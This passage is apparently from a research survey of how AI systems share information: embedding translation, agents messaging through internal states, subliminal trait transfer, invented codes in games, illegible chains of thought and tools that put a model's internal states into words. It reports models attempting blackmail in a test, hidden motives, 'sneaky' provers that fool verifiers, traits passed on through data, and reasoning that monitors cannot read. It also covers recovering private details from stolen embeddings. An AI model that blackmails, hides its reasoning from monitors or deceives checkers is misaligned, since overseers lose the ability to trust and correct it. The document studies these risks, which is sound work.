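The perfect scores in the last row are the least impressive, because GTE and Stella both build on BERT, an older language model, and their embeddings were already compatible. Even without translation, GTE's embeddings matched the right Stella embedding every time. For the other pairs in the table, untranslated embeddings scored zero, so the translator accounts for those pairs' results.

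It had trained only on the Wikipedia-based text, which rarely uses much of the vocabulary in the medical records. On tweets it did much better, getting between 53 and 100 per cent correct. Even with 1 per cent correct on medical records, the translation kept a rough idea of the content, though it lost the details. From GTR to E5, the right record came on average about 1,400th out of 8,192, where guessing would put it around 4,096th.

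The other bad cases involve CLIP, a model trained on pictures as well as text. The translator found the right text 0 per cent of the time from GTE to CLIP and 1 per cent from E5 to CLIP. It succeeded 35 per cent of the time from Granite to CLIP but 72 per cent from CLIP to Granite, so success in one direction is a poor guide to success in the other.

Jha and colleagues also report how closely the translated embeddings point in the same direction as the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match. From GTR to E5, vec2vec scored 0.83 and picked the right text 84 per cent of the time. A simpler method used for comparison also scored 0.83, but essentially never picked the right text. Most E5 embeddings must lie fairly close together, so a translation can score well without being accurate enough to identify the right text.

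The method is also fragile. When Jha and colleagues left out the return trip, the similarity requirement or the critics for the common format, accuracy from GTE to GTR fell from 91 per cent to zero. With 50,000 GTE embeddings instead of a million, accuracy was still 81 per cent, but with 10,000 it was 1 per cent. Training was unstable enough that they ran it from several random starts and kept the best run.

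When translation works, someone who has stolen embeddings can recover useful information from them. Jha and colleagues translated embeddings of emails from Enron, a defunct energy company, and used an existing tool to turn the results into text. For the best pairs of models, GPT-4o classified the text as revealing something about the original email, such as a name or the subject of an expense report, in up to 80 per cent of cases. Translation preserved medical details less well. When the two models had different origins, the ten most likely disease descriptions included a correct one for 9 to 36 per cent of records, compared with at least 76 per cent for untranslated embeddings.

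### Sending internal states in place of text

An embedding summarises a finished text. A language model also has internal states while it writes, and these contain far more information than the word it chooses. Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, quote estimates of about 15 bits for a word or piece of a word and 40,000 bits for one internal state. They built a system called Interlat, in which one model plans a task and a second carries it out. The first model sends the second the internal states from its last layer, one for each step of the plan it writes, instead of the words.

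The receiver can't read the incoming states directly. Du and colleagues added an *adapter*, a small trainable network that rescales and converts them for the receiver, and trained the two together. During training they replaced a random share of the message, from none to all of it, with the corresponding words of the written plan. They also rewarded the receiver for responding differently to the right message than to one from another task, and for staying close to what it would have done with the written plan. For about the first 2,000 steps the receiver responded the same way to both messages, then rather suddenly began to respond differently.

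Most of the tests used ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, first for tasks seen in training and then for unseen ones. The sender and receiver were versions of the same model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1-8B.

| Condition | Qwen, seen / unseen | Llama, seen / unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Internal states | 70.5 / 65.4 | 70.7 / 70.9 |
| The written plan in their place | 64.3 / 62.4 | 62.9 / 60.8 |
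| Internal states from another task | 61.4 / 61.9 | 65.0 / 63.4 |
| No message | 62.1 / 62.2 | 63.6 / 58.4 |
| A model trained on written plans | 67.1 / 64.9 | 69.4 / 70.8 |
| A model trained without plans | 65.7 / 62.7 | 67.2 / 70.3 |

Without the adapter, the Qwen receiver wrote fluently but completed only about 4 per cent of the tasks. Without the gradual mixing of words and states, it completed 33 per cent of the seen tasks and 21 per cent of the unseen ones. The adapter was needed even though the sender and receiver were closely related. One likely reason is that the states come from the end of one network and go in at the beginning of another, which takes input in a different format.

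The internal states scored 3 to 10 points higher than the written plan. The fairer comparison is with a model trained on written plans from the start, and the gain over that model was 1 to 3 points on seen tasks and half a point or less on unseen ones. The gain was larger with a much smaller Qwen model, at 3 and 7 points. On a set of mathematics problems, internal states did slightly worse than training on written reasoning (36.9 per cent correct against 38.4), although they did slightly better on the hardest problems.

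It is also unclear how much of the message the receiver uses. Du and colleagues replaced the states with random numbers that had the same mean and the same overall pattern of variation. The larger Qwen model then completed 64.9 per cent of unseen tasks, half a point less than with the real message. The smaller one dropped from 57.5 to 34.3 per cent, so it evidently depended on the message's details.

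In the test most relevant to how different two systems can be, Du and colleagues trained a Llama receiver on states from a Qwen sender. It completed 71.0 per cent of the seen tasks and 71.4 per cent of the unseen ones, at most half a percentage point more than with a Llama sender. They take this as a further gain from combining different models, but the difference is too small to support that. The result does show that using a sender from a different model family did not reduce performance once the receiver had been trained.

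Training also allowed much shorter messages. A sender trained to compress its message into eight states took 0.2 seconds instead of 9.2, and the receiver still completed 66.4 per cent of the seen tasks. On unseen tasks it completed 60.5 per cent, which is no better than without a message.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes how one language model passed a preference to another through data containing nothing a reader would recognise as a message. The researchers instructed the first model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers, then trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the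 time afterwards.

Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student in the same way. One teacher had become generally ill-behaved after training on insecure code. Its students gave harmful answers to nearly 10 per cent of ordinary questions, although Cloud and colleagues had also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the training data.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Training on numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen student. The exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which could influence each other and reportedly started from the same initial weights. Showing a model the numbers in its prompt, without training on them, did not produce the effect.

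A short calculation suggests why the starting point matters. Suppose the teacher differs from the student only by a small change Δ in its weights. Let the matrix *J* describe how the student's outputs on some input respond to small changes in each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. One small training step of size *η*, which reduces the squared difference, changes the student's weights by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, we multiply the two changes together:

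$$\Delta\cdot\left(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\right)=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The result is never negative, whatever the input. So imitating the teacher on lists of numbers also moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, or at worst leaves them no closer. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version. If the two networks start from different weights, Δ describes a change to a different network, and there is no reason to expect it to be relevant to the student.

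Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* and traced most of it to a few places in the data where teachers with different preferences would have written different things. When they excluded those places from training, the trait mostly stopped transferring. Slightly rewording the prompts usually suppressed the effect too. The effect therefore seems real but fragile, and far more dependent on common ancestry than vec2vec or Interlat is.

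### Similar arrangements and shared meanings

None of these experiments measures shared meaning directly. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structures are not enough to show that two networks represent the same thing, because a structure might track something that tends to accompany the thing it seems to represent. If every picture of a cow in the data also has grass in it, two networks can both group those pictures together while one responds to the cow and the other to the grass. Counting shared neighbours would not reveal this difference, but testing both networks on a picture of a cow on a beach might.

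Transfer is better evidence because the receiver has to use what it gets, but it doesn't establish shared meaning. The student that came to favour owls learned nothing about owls from the numbers. Training on those numbers changed its weights, much as a drug can change someone's mood without their learning anything. An Interlat receiver might use a message only as a hint about what kind of task it faces.

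Agreement between networks does not make either of them easier for people to understand. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two networks could converge on a distinction for which people have no adequate concept.

The networks also have a lot in common before any exchange begins. They learned from text that people wrote, or from pictures that people took and captioned, much of it from the internet. Even the thief with the stolen database knows that both sets of embeddings represent English text. So Granite's embeddings may translate well into GTR's because any capable system would arrange the world this way, or only because both networks learned from people who arrange it this way. Testing which explanation is right would require comparing networks whose data have no human source in common, such as one trained on English text and another on the echoes that a bat hears.

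## Codes that training produces, between agents and in written reasoning

Two programs can learn to communicate just by playing a game together, without any human text, so the code they develop can differ greatly from any human language. Researchers can record every message and know exactly what each program saw, which they cannot do with whales. The code can work almost perfectly between the two programs that developed it and fail with any other program. A related problem has appeared in language models, whose written reasoning sometimes becomes impossible for people to follow.

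### Codes invented for a game

In a *referential game*, a sender sees an object and describes it in symbols, and a receiver must use the message to pick out the object. The symbols mean nothing at the start. Both players get a reward when the receiver is right, and training strengthens the choices that led to the reward. *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (2016) proposed a research programme based on such games and examined which features of the environment lead to codes that resemble human language.

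Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) found in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* that two agents can succeed at a communication game without developing a natural language. The game used 64 objects, each with one of four colours, four styles and four shapes. The answerer saw the object, and the questioner had to name two of its properties, such as colour and shape. Only the questioner knew which two were needed. They had two rounds, each with a one-symbol question and a one-symbol answer.

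When each player had 64 symbols, they solved the game almost perfectly on the objects used in training, but the answerer mostly ignored the questions. It used its two symbols together as a code for the whole object. For example, both "14, 31" and "40, 1" meant a red filled triangle. There are 4,096 possible pairs for 64 objects, so the players didn't need a symbol that meant "red". On objects held back from training, the questioner was right only 25.6 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent for guessing, because the players had no agreed codes for those objects.

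Kottur and colleagues then allowed three question symbols and twelve answer symbols, enough for one per property and one per value, but the players still didn't use them that way. The questioner used its first symbol to request a pair of properties, and the answerer's two symbols together picked out one of the 16 possible combinations, so neither answer symbol had a fixed meaning on its own. This code did better on new objects, but it failed on combinations of values absent from training.

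The players developed a more familiar kind of code only when the answerer had four symbols and lost its memory between rounds. It could no longer tell the first question from the second, so each answer had to make sense by itself. One question came to mean "what colour?", and the answer "1" to that question always meant blue. The catalogue code has no reusable parts like these, or like the repeated words that made it possible to translate the Welsh sentences about fish.

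### Playing Hanabi with a stranger

Even a successful code may be useless to an equally capable player who learned a different one. Researchers often study this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players lay out cards in five colours, each in order from 1 to 5. They can see each other's cards but not their own, so they depend on a limited supply of hints about colour and number. Regular partners develop conventions that let a hint convey more than its literal meaning.

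In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) used a leading method called SAD to train agents by *self-play*, in which an agent practises with itself as its partner. The agents averaged 23.97 points with the partners they had trained with, but 2.52 in *cross-play*, where agents from separate training runs played together. For instance, one agent hinted at the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

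A simpler game illustrates their remedy. Two strangers must each choose one of ten levers without speaking. If they choose the same one, they share a prize, which is 1 point for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the other. A pair that trains together might settle on the third lever and score 1 every time, but another pair could settle on the seventh. Two strangers who each pick at random from the nine better levers will match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. They would do much better if both chose the 0.9 lever.

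*Other-Play* trains agents to make this kind of choice. Let $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ be the two players' strategies and $J$ their average score together. Self-play looks for the strategies with the highest $J(\pi^1,\pi^2)$. Other-Play instead maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J\left(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2)\right)\right]$$

where *φ* is a relabelling that leaves the rules of the game unchanged, and $\mathbb{E}_{\phi}$ is the average over all of them. In Hanabi, one can permute the five colours in 120 ways without changing the game. During training, each agent sees the colours under its own random permutation, so a convention that depends on blue in particular stops paying off.

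| Training method | With training partner | In cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD and Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD and an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD, the extra task and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

In the extra task, the agent predicts whether each of its own cards is playable or safe to discard, which encourages it to act on the literal meaning of the hints. Other-Play barely lowers scores in self-play and raises them a lot in cross-play. But it doesn't prevent every private convention. One agent used a hint about *any* colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works equally well however the colours are permuted.

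Hu and colleagues also had 20 members of a board game club play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. The players averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The test was small and preliminary, but the Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and lower on three.

With three players, the gap between self-play and cross-play was larger. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that Other-Play agents averaged 23.98 with their training partners, 17.36 in cross-play and 12.18 with Clone Bot, a stand-in for human players. The paper introduces a method that trains an agent to interpret earlier moves as if its partner had chosen them at random, so at first the agent relies only on a hint's literal meaning.

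Hanabi cross-play between agents trained with the same method is now nearly as good as self-play. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) achieved this in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* by using a standard training method with a larger *entropy bonus*, a reward for keeping one's choices varied. An agent loses some of this bonus when it commits to one of several equally good conventions, so if the bonus is large enough, the agent will rely on moves that make sense without a convention. After training, it always makes the move it rates highest.

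| Players | Low bonus, self-play / cross-play | High bonus, self-play / cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 / 15.45 | 24.48 / 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 / 3.57 | 24.48 / 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 / 0.31 | 24.34 / 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 / 0.32 | 23.32 / 21.27 |

Five agents trained with the low bonus each averaged about 24 points with their own partners but scored almost nothing together. With the high bonus, a different network design raised the five-player cross-play score to 23.59. Forkel and colleagues also prove that, in an idealised form of training, every run ends with the same strategy if the bonus is above some level.

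But that strategy may be a poor one. In another cooperative game, Yokai, the gap closed only when the bonus was so high that the agents could no longer learn to play well. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) used the same game to test whether Other-Play depends on details of the code. They trained agents with 22 versions of the program and kept the 11 versions whose agents played well enough in self-play. Cross-play averaged 4.89 points within a version and 4.85 between versions, so the details made no measurable difference. However, a single team wrote all the versions, and independent developers might differ more.

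### Strangers who share a language

Language models have much more common ground in a game like Hanabi than self-play agents do, since they have all learned from human text. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested teams that combined one Grok 3 Mini with one or more copies of o4-mini. Teams of only Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points, teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3, and the mixed teams scored in between. The mixed teams' scores did not collapse as they did when different self-play agents were paired, but this evidence is preliminary because it comes from one pair of models, and neither plays Hanabi very well.

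Common ground can also mislead. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog. She can turn a light on or leave it off without losing points, or she can give up 5 points to show Bob the animal. The players gain 10 points if Bob names the animal correctly and lose 10 if he is wrong. If Bob is equally likely to read the light either way, signalling with it earns 0 points on average, while showing him the animal always earns a net 5.

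As Alice, Gemini 3 Pro noted that there was no inherent reason to prefer one convention, then concluded that "on" usually goes with the first option, the cat. As Bob, GPT-5.2 treated the dog as the natural meaning of "on". Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, usually found the safe strategy. Newer models did not reliably do better: GPT-5.6 Sol showed Bob the animal far less often than GPT-5.2 did.

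Models did worse when told that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 went from showing Bob the animal about 75 per cent of the time to about 5 per cent. Otherwise it turned on the light regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from it. Hayler and colleagues also had models write programs to play the game. These often relied on alphabetical order, which can reverse when the description is in another language, since "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat) in German.

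A short written rule, shared by both players, against using any convention that an equivalent one could replace helped. With this rule, models consistently chose the safe 5 points in the cat and dog game. The rule reduced failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But it also made the models too cautious in games where they had time to establish a convention as they played.

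### Translating an invented code

The people who train two agents can give them shared rules, but someone who finds an unfamiliar code has to translate it. In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) tried to translate agents' codes into English. Like the biologist with the whale recordings, they worked without messages paired with their meanings, but they could check their translations.

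Levy and colleagues trained pairs of agents to communicate about photographs. The sender saw a photograph and wrote six symbols from an alphabet of 64, and the receiver had to pick the photograph out of ten. The researchers varied how similar the other nine were and trained several pairs on each version. They then took a language model trained on English, trained it further on the agents' messages, and had it translate back and forth between the code and English. It learned to recover the original text from these translations and from deliberately damaged sentences. The English material included captions that people had written for the same collection of photographs.

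They scored each translation by its similarity to the closest of five human captions for the photograph. The table uses BLEU, a standard 0-to-100 measure of how many words and short phrases two texts share.

| The other nine photographs, when the target shows a giraffe | Receiver correct | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 80% | 6.85 |
| From nine different categories | 78% | 9.21 |
| From the same broad group, such as animals | 77% | 6.08 |
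| Other giraffes | 71% | 7.41 |

These scores are low, although the same method scored only 5.65 on Chinese captions, with fewer examples to learn from. The translations usually captured the main subject of a photograph and missed the details. Some also added things that weren't there, such as a computer mouse. On another measure, of how well a text fits the photograph, the best translations scored 0.19, human captions 0.29, and translations of messages from untrained agents 0.15.

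Messages from untrained agents gave a BLEU score of only 0.07, which suggests that the trained agents' messages carried information the translator could use. But this is a weak comparison, because a translator could match some words in a real caption just by writing a typical one. It would be useful to know how well a typical caption would score.

Harder games didn't consistently produce codes that were easier to translate, although Levy and colleagues had expected them to, because they thought the codes would be more like human language. The code for telling apart animals or other similar things used the widest range of symbols and was the hardest to translate. When all ten photographs showed the same kind of thing, the agents used fewer symbols. The researchers suspect that the agents were describing simple features such as camera angle, background and size. The code was easiest to translate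 when the photographs came from different categories, perhaps because the sender then had most reason to name the category, as a human caption does.

This doesn't contradict the earlier theorem that more complex languages can be easier to translate, because the theorem measures complexity by the links between concepts, not by the variety of symbols. The agents also had more in common than two independent systems would, since both used the same image network, already trained to recognise objects from labelled photographs. Even so, the translator did well on different photographs for different pairs of agents, which Levy and colleagues take as a sign that each pair had developed its own code.

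### Reasoning that people find hard to read

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Developers often train these models by rewarding correct final answers. If the reward depends only on the answer, the reasoning doesn't have to stay readable, just as Kottur's game didn't require a symbol for "red". OpenAI's model o3 once wrote "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours* quotes this phrase and attributes it to gradual drift. The commenter doubts that it is a more efficient language, because an efficient language would be unlikely to repeat a word for no reason.

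*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* compares 14 models. DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then gave coherent answers. Anthropic's Claude models wrote more readable reasoning. DeepSeek trained R1 and R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3, which almost never wrote illegibly, and this suggests that the later training caused the problem. The reasoning tended to become less readable as it went on, and it was less readable on harder questions.

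It is less clear whether the unreadable parts helped. A model's accuracy fell sharply when it had only the readable parts of its reasoning to work from. The missing parts may have been useful, or the gaps themselves may have confused the model. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* also compares many responses to the same question, which avoids this problem, and reports no real correlation between unreadable reasoning and performance.

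The result for R1 has also been hard to reproduce. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeats the R1 test with the same code but uses a different hosting company. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30. No response scored above 5, whereas 29.4 per cent had scored above 7 in the original test. Some of the unreadable text may therefore have come from how the model was hosted rather than from R1's training. The repeat did not cover QwQ or R1-Zero.

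A commenter on *Exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought* suggests another reason why studies might disagree. Gibberish may first appear by accident, and a model may only later depend on it. Researchers who test models at different stages would then find gibberish that does nothing, that ordinary words could replace, or that the model depends on.

A model can learn to reason in symbols that have no meaning for people. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes a model trained to write its reasoning in invented symbols. It scored 90.6 on a test where a version that reasoned in words scored 92.6. Shuffling the symbols lowered the score to 82.8, so their order evidently mattered. A few symbols were very common and many were rare, as with words in human languages. These similarities don't reveal what the symbols mean.

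### Readable, complete and correct

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores two aspects of readability separately, each on a five-level scale. *Legibility* is whether a person who speaks the user's language can follow the text. *Coverage* is whether the text contains all the steps that someone with the user's expertise would need to reach the same answer. A text can score high on one and low on the other, as when confused reasoning is written in plain English or complete reasoning is written in a language the user can't read.

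*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) uses a test closer to the idea of usable meaning. The test cuts off a model's reasoning about a mathematics problem before the answer, then has a language model predict the answer from that reasoning without seeing the original problem. In one version, the same model writes the reasoning and predicts the answer. If that model had developed a private code, it might do well where other models failed.

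Reasoning that is easy to read may still be wrong. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports on small language models trained on arithmetic problems with valid worked solutions. On the hardest problems, 31.6 per cent of the models' correct answers came with invalid reasoning. The models had no incentive to hide anything. They may have done some useful calculation that the text did not record, but a person who learned the method from the invalid reasoning would have learned a mistake.

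Developers have a practical interest in these codes. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* lists monitoring written reasoning as a safeguard, alongside safety training and behavioural testing.

### Training for a weaker reader

A developer can also reward a model for writing solutions that a weaker system can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, adapted the idea of an interactive proof to language models. They trained three models in repeated rounds:

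1. A small verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct.
2. A "helpful" prover learned to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept.
3. A "sneaky" prover learned to write incorrect solutions that would fool the verifier.

Over the rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues then gave solutions to people who had limited time to check them. As training went on, people became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although that prover had trained only against a small model. People became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. Training can therefore make wrong solutions more convincing as well as right ones clearer. The verifier has only learned from examples, so it lacks the protection that interactive proofs gave Bob against a deceptive Alice.

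Training a prover to write for a weaker verifier may reduce its accuracy, because it discourages correct solutions that the verifier can't follow. The helpful prover did improve, but a prover trained only to be correct might have improved more.

More recently, in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) studied whether weaker models can use what stronger ones write. They point out that weaker models already read strong models' reasoning, because developers use it to train smaller models and may use cheaper models to monitor it. Researchers can test whether writing is readable far more often with a smaller model than with a person, but Kirchner's experiment is only one piece of evidence that what helps a small model also helps people.

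## Experiments on putting a model's internal states into words

A model's written reasoning can be readable and still leave out much of what the model computes, so researchers have tried to translate the model's internal states into words. Their results give some idea of how much of a language model's processing human language can express.

### A round trip through text

A description of a model's internal state can't be checked against a correct answer, because nobody knows in advance what the state represents. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, therefore use a *natural language autoencoder*, which turns an internal state into a description in English and then turns the description back into an internal state. If the rebuilt state is close to the original, the description has preserved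 much of the original's information.

The method uses two modified copies of the model under study:

1. The *verbalizer* receives one internal state, usually from about two thirds of the way through the model's layers, in the slot where the numbers for a word would normally go. It then writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. (A *token* is a word or part of a word.)
2. The *reconstructor* reads the description, without access to the original state, and produces its own version of that state.

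Training rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt state is close to the original, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring it closer. At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an internal state in place of a word. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. It read passages and described what a language model would need to track to predict the next words.

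If *h* is the original state, $\hat h$ the rebuilt one and $\bar h$ the average of all states, the score is

$$1-\frac{\text{average of }\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\text{average of }\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

A perfect match scores 1, and guessing the average state every time scores 0. The autoencoders scored 0.3 to 0.4 after learning from the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training. A score of 0.7 means the squared error is 30 per cent of the error from always guessing the average.

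The score of 60 to 80 per cent may understate or overstate how much of what these models represent can be expressed in English. It was still rising slowly when the researchers stopped training, so part of the loss depends on when they stopped. The score can also be too high because the reconstructor has the same early layers as the model. If the verbalizer simply copied out the original text, the reconstructor could in principle recompute the state from it, and nobody would have learned what the state represents. The token limit prevents the verbalizer from copying long texts in full, though some descriptions do quote sentences from them.

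The verbalizer and reconstructor might also develop a private code, like the agents that invented codes to play a game. In early runs without the summaries, some descriptions became garbled while the score went up. But when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the final descriptions, translated them into French or shuffled their points, the score fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to have relied mostly on the words' ordinary meanings.

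### True, false and useful descriptions

A description can have an ordinary meaning and still be wrong. The verbalizer made false claims about the original text at a substantial rate, and training did not reduce that rate. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. The descriptions were more reliable about general themes than about details. A claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring internal states.

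*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) suggests why training leaves these errors in place. In one test, a scoring model compared the true description of a state with descriptions of other states, and it scored the true one higher in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternatives were fluent descriptions that falsified one, two or four of the true description's claims, it preferred the true one only 56 to 64 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. The training rewards a description for distinguishing one state from the others, which it can do without being accurate. Similarly, "the man in the green hat" will identify the right person at a party even if his hat is blue, as long as nobody else is wearing a hat.

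Even so, people and other models can use the descriptions. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions of its internal states mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and before anything in the question suggested it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples had questions translated into English but answers left in the original language. They then found such examples in the training data. This is good evidence for their explanation because it doesn't depend on the verbalizer.

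*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test that is close to the working definition of usable meaning. The model Qwen3-8B had to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English, out of nine possible languages. It was given either the essay or descriptions of four to eight of its own internal states from when it read the essay. The model was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 ways of asking that were tried. Its internal states evidently contained information that it could not report from the text alone.

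Descriptions also helped in a test with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden motive. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an AI auditor without access to the training data found the motive 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the descriptions and less than 3 per cent of the time with only its other tools.

Researchers can test whether a description captures something that affects the model's behaviour by editing the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with Claude Opus 4.6 as it completed a couplet about a man who grabs a carrot. The description suggested that the model was preparing to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with the related words, and rebuilt one state from the original description and another from the edited one. They then added the difference between these two states to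 the model's own state. About half the time, the model ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead.

That edit contained the word "mouse", so it may simply have made the word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the instructions showed that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. Editing the description to mention a penalty instead of a reward made odd answers more common, although the edit named no number to choose. However, the model's original behaviour depended on small details of the set-up, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

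The descriptions are harder to check when they concern what a model has recognised about its situation. Anthropic reports that the descriptions indicated awareness of being tested on 26 per cent of the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, but in less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. The rate fell when researchers made test questions more realistic, and changed as expected when they adjusted the internal states directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that a state that merely tracked the typical format of a benchmark would pass the same checks. The objection seems right, because the checks show that the descriptions track some difference between tests and ordinary use, not that the model represents the fact that it is being tested.

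### Words that a model is ready to say

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use a simpler method that doesn't involve training a second model to write descriptions. They ask which words an internal state makes a model more likely to say, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ, they calculate how a tiny change in the internal state at one position in a text would change the model's final state at that position and at later ones. They then average the result over many positions in a thousand passages:

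$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

The result is a table of numbers that converts a state at layer ℓ into an approximate final state. A model's last step turns its final state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Applying that step to the approximate final state gives a ranked list of tokens. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the *Jacobian lens* because a table of such rates of change is called a Jacobian.

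The averaging matters because a state can have different effects in different texts. Suppose a quiz tells the model to answer "yes" if an animal is a spider. In that quiz, a state that represents a spider makes "yes" more likely, but in most other texts it doesn't. Averaging over a thousand passages largely removes such one-off effects and leaves a general tendency to say "spider".

The lens can show steps the model never writes down. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appeared in the lens, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. The researchers then replaced the part of the state that stood for "spider" with the corresponding part for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6.

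Each token has its own direction in the space of possible internal states. Since there are more tokens than dimensions, combining enough of these directions could probably produce any state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the *J-space* as the states that can be made by combining a small number of directions, usually no more than 25, all with positive weights. The J-space part of a state is the closest such combination to it.

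This part never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the internal states. The lens also gave readable results only from about a third of the way through the layers, and in the last few layers it mostly showed the next word.

### Testing whether the small part matters

The J-space by definition affects what a model says, so we should expect that changing it can change a report. To test whether it matters more than the rest of the internal state, Gurnee and colleagues split the pattern for a concept into its J-space part and the remainder. In the first experiment, they asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. In the second, they asked questions with an unspoken intermediate step, like the one about the spider. In both, they swapped the pattern for one concept with the pattern for another. The table shows how often the new concept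 reached the model's top five answers in the first experiment, and how often the model's top answer changed to match the new concept in the second.

| What they swapped | Naming a thought | Two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| The directions for the words themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The J-space part of the pattern | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the relevant J-space content held fixed | 0% | 6% |

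In the first experiment, the J-space part contained only 6 or 7 per cent of a typical pattern's variation, and the researchers made all the changes equally large. In the second, it contained roughly 10 to 15 per cent. The last row suggests that the remainder had most of its effect by changing the J-space in later layers.

The second experiment matters more because the model never has to say the intermediate word. The direction for "spider" might contain some of the direction for "8", which would make the swap weaker evidence of an intermediate step. But swapping the intermediate concepts took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers, as one would expect if the model first identified the animal and then recalled how many legs it has.

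Other tasks hardly used the J-space. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its internal states. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest word directions at each position. At the strongest setting, the model answered almost none of the two-step questions correctly, but did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions and at judging whether a text was positive or negative. It also did much better on mathematics problems when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once. Anthropic therefore says the J-space is not involved in most of what the model does.

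The lens also produced evidence about whether models recognise tests. In a test where Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive, Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The model then wrote that it was being tested in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. This is stronger evidence than a description alone, because the behaviour changed as the ordinary meaning of the words would suggest.

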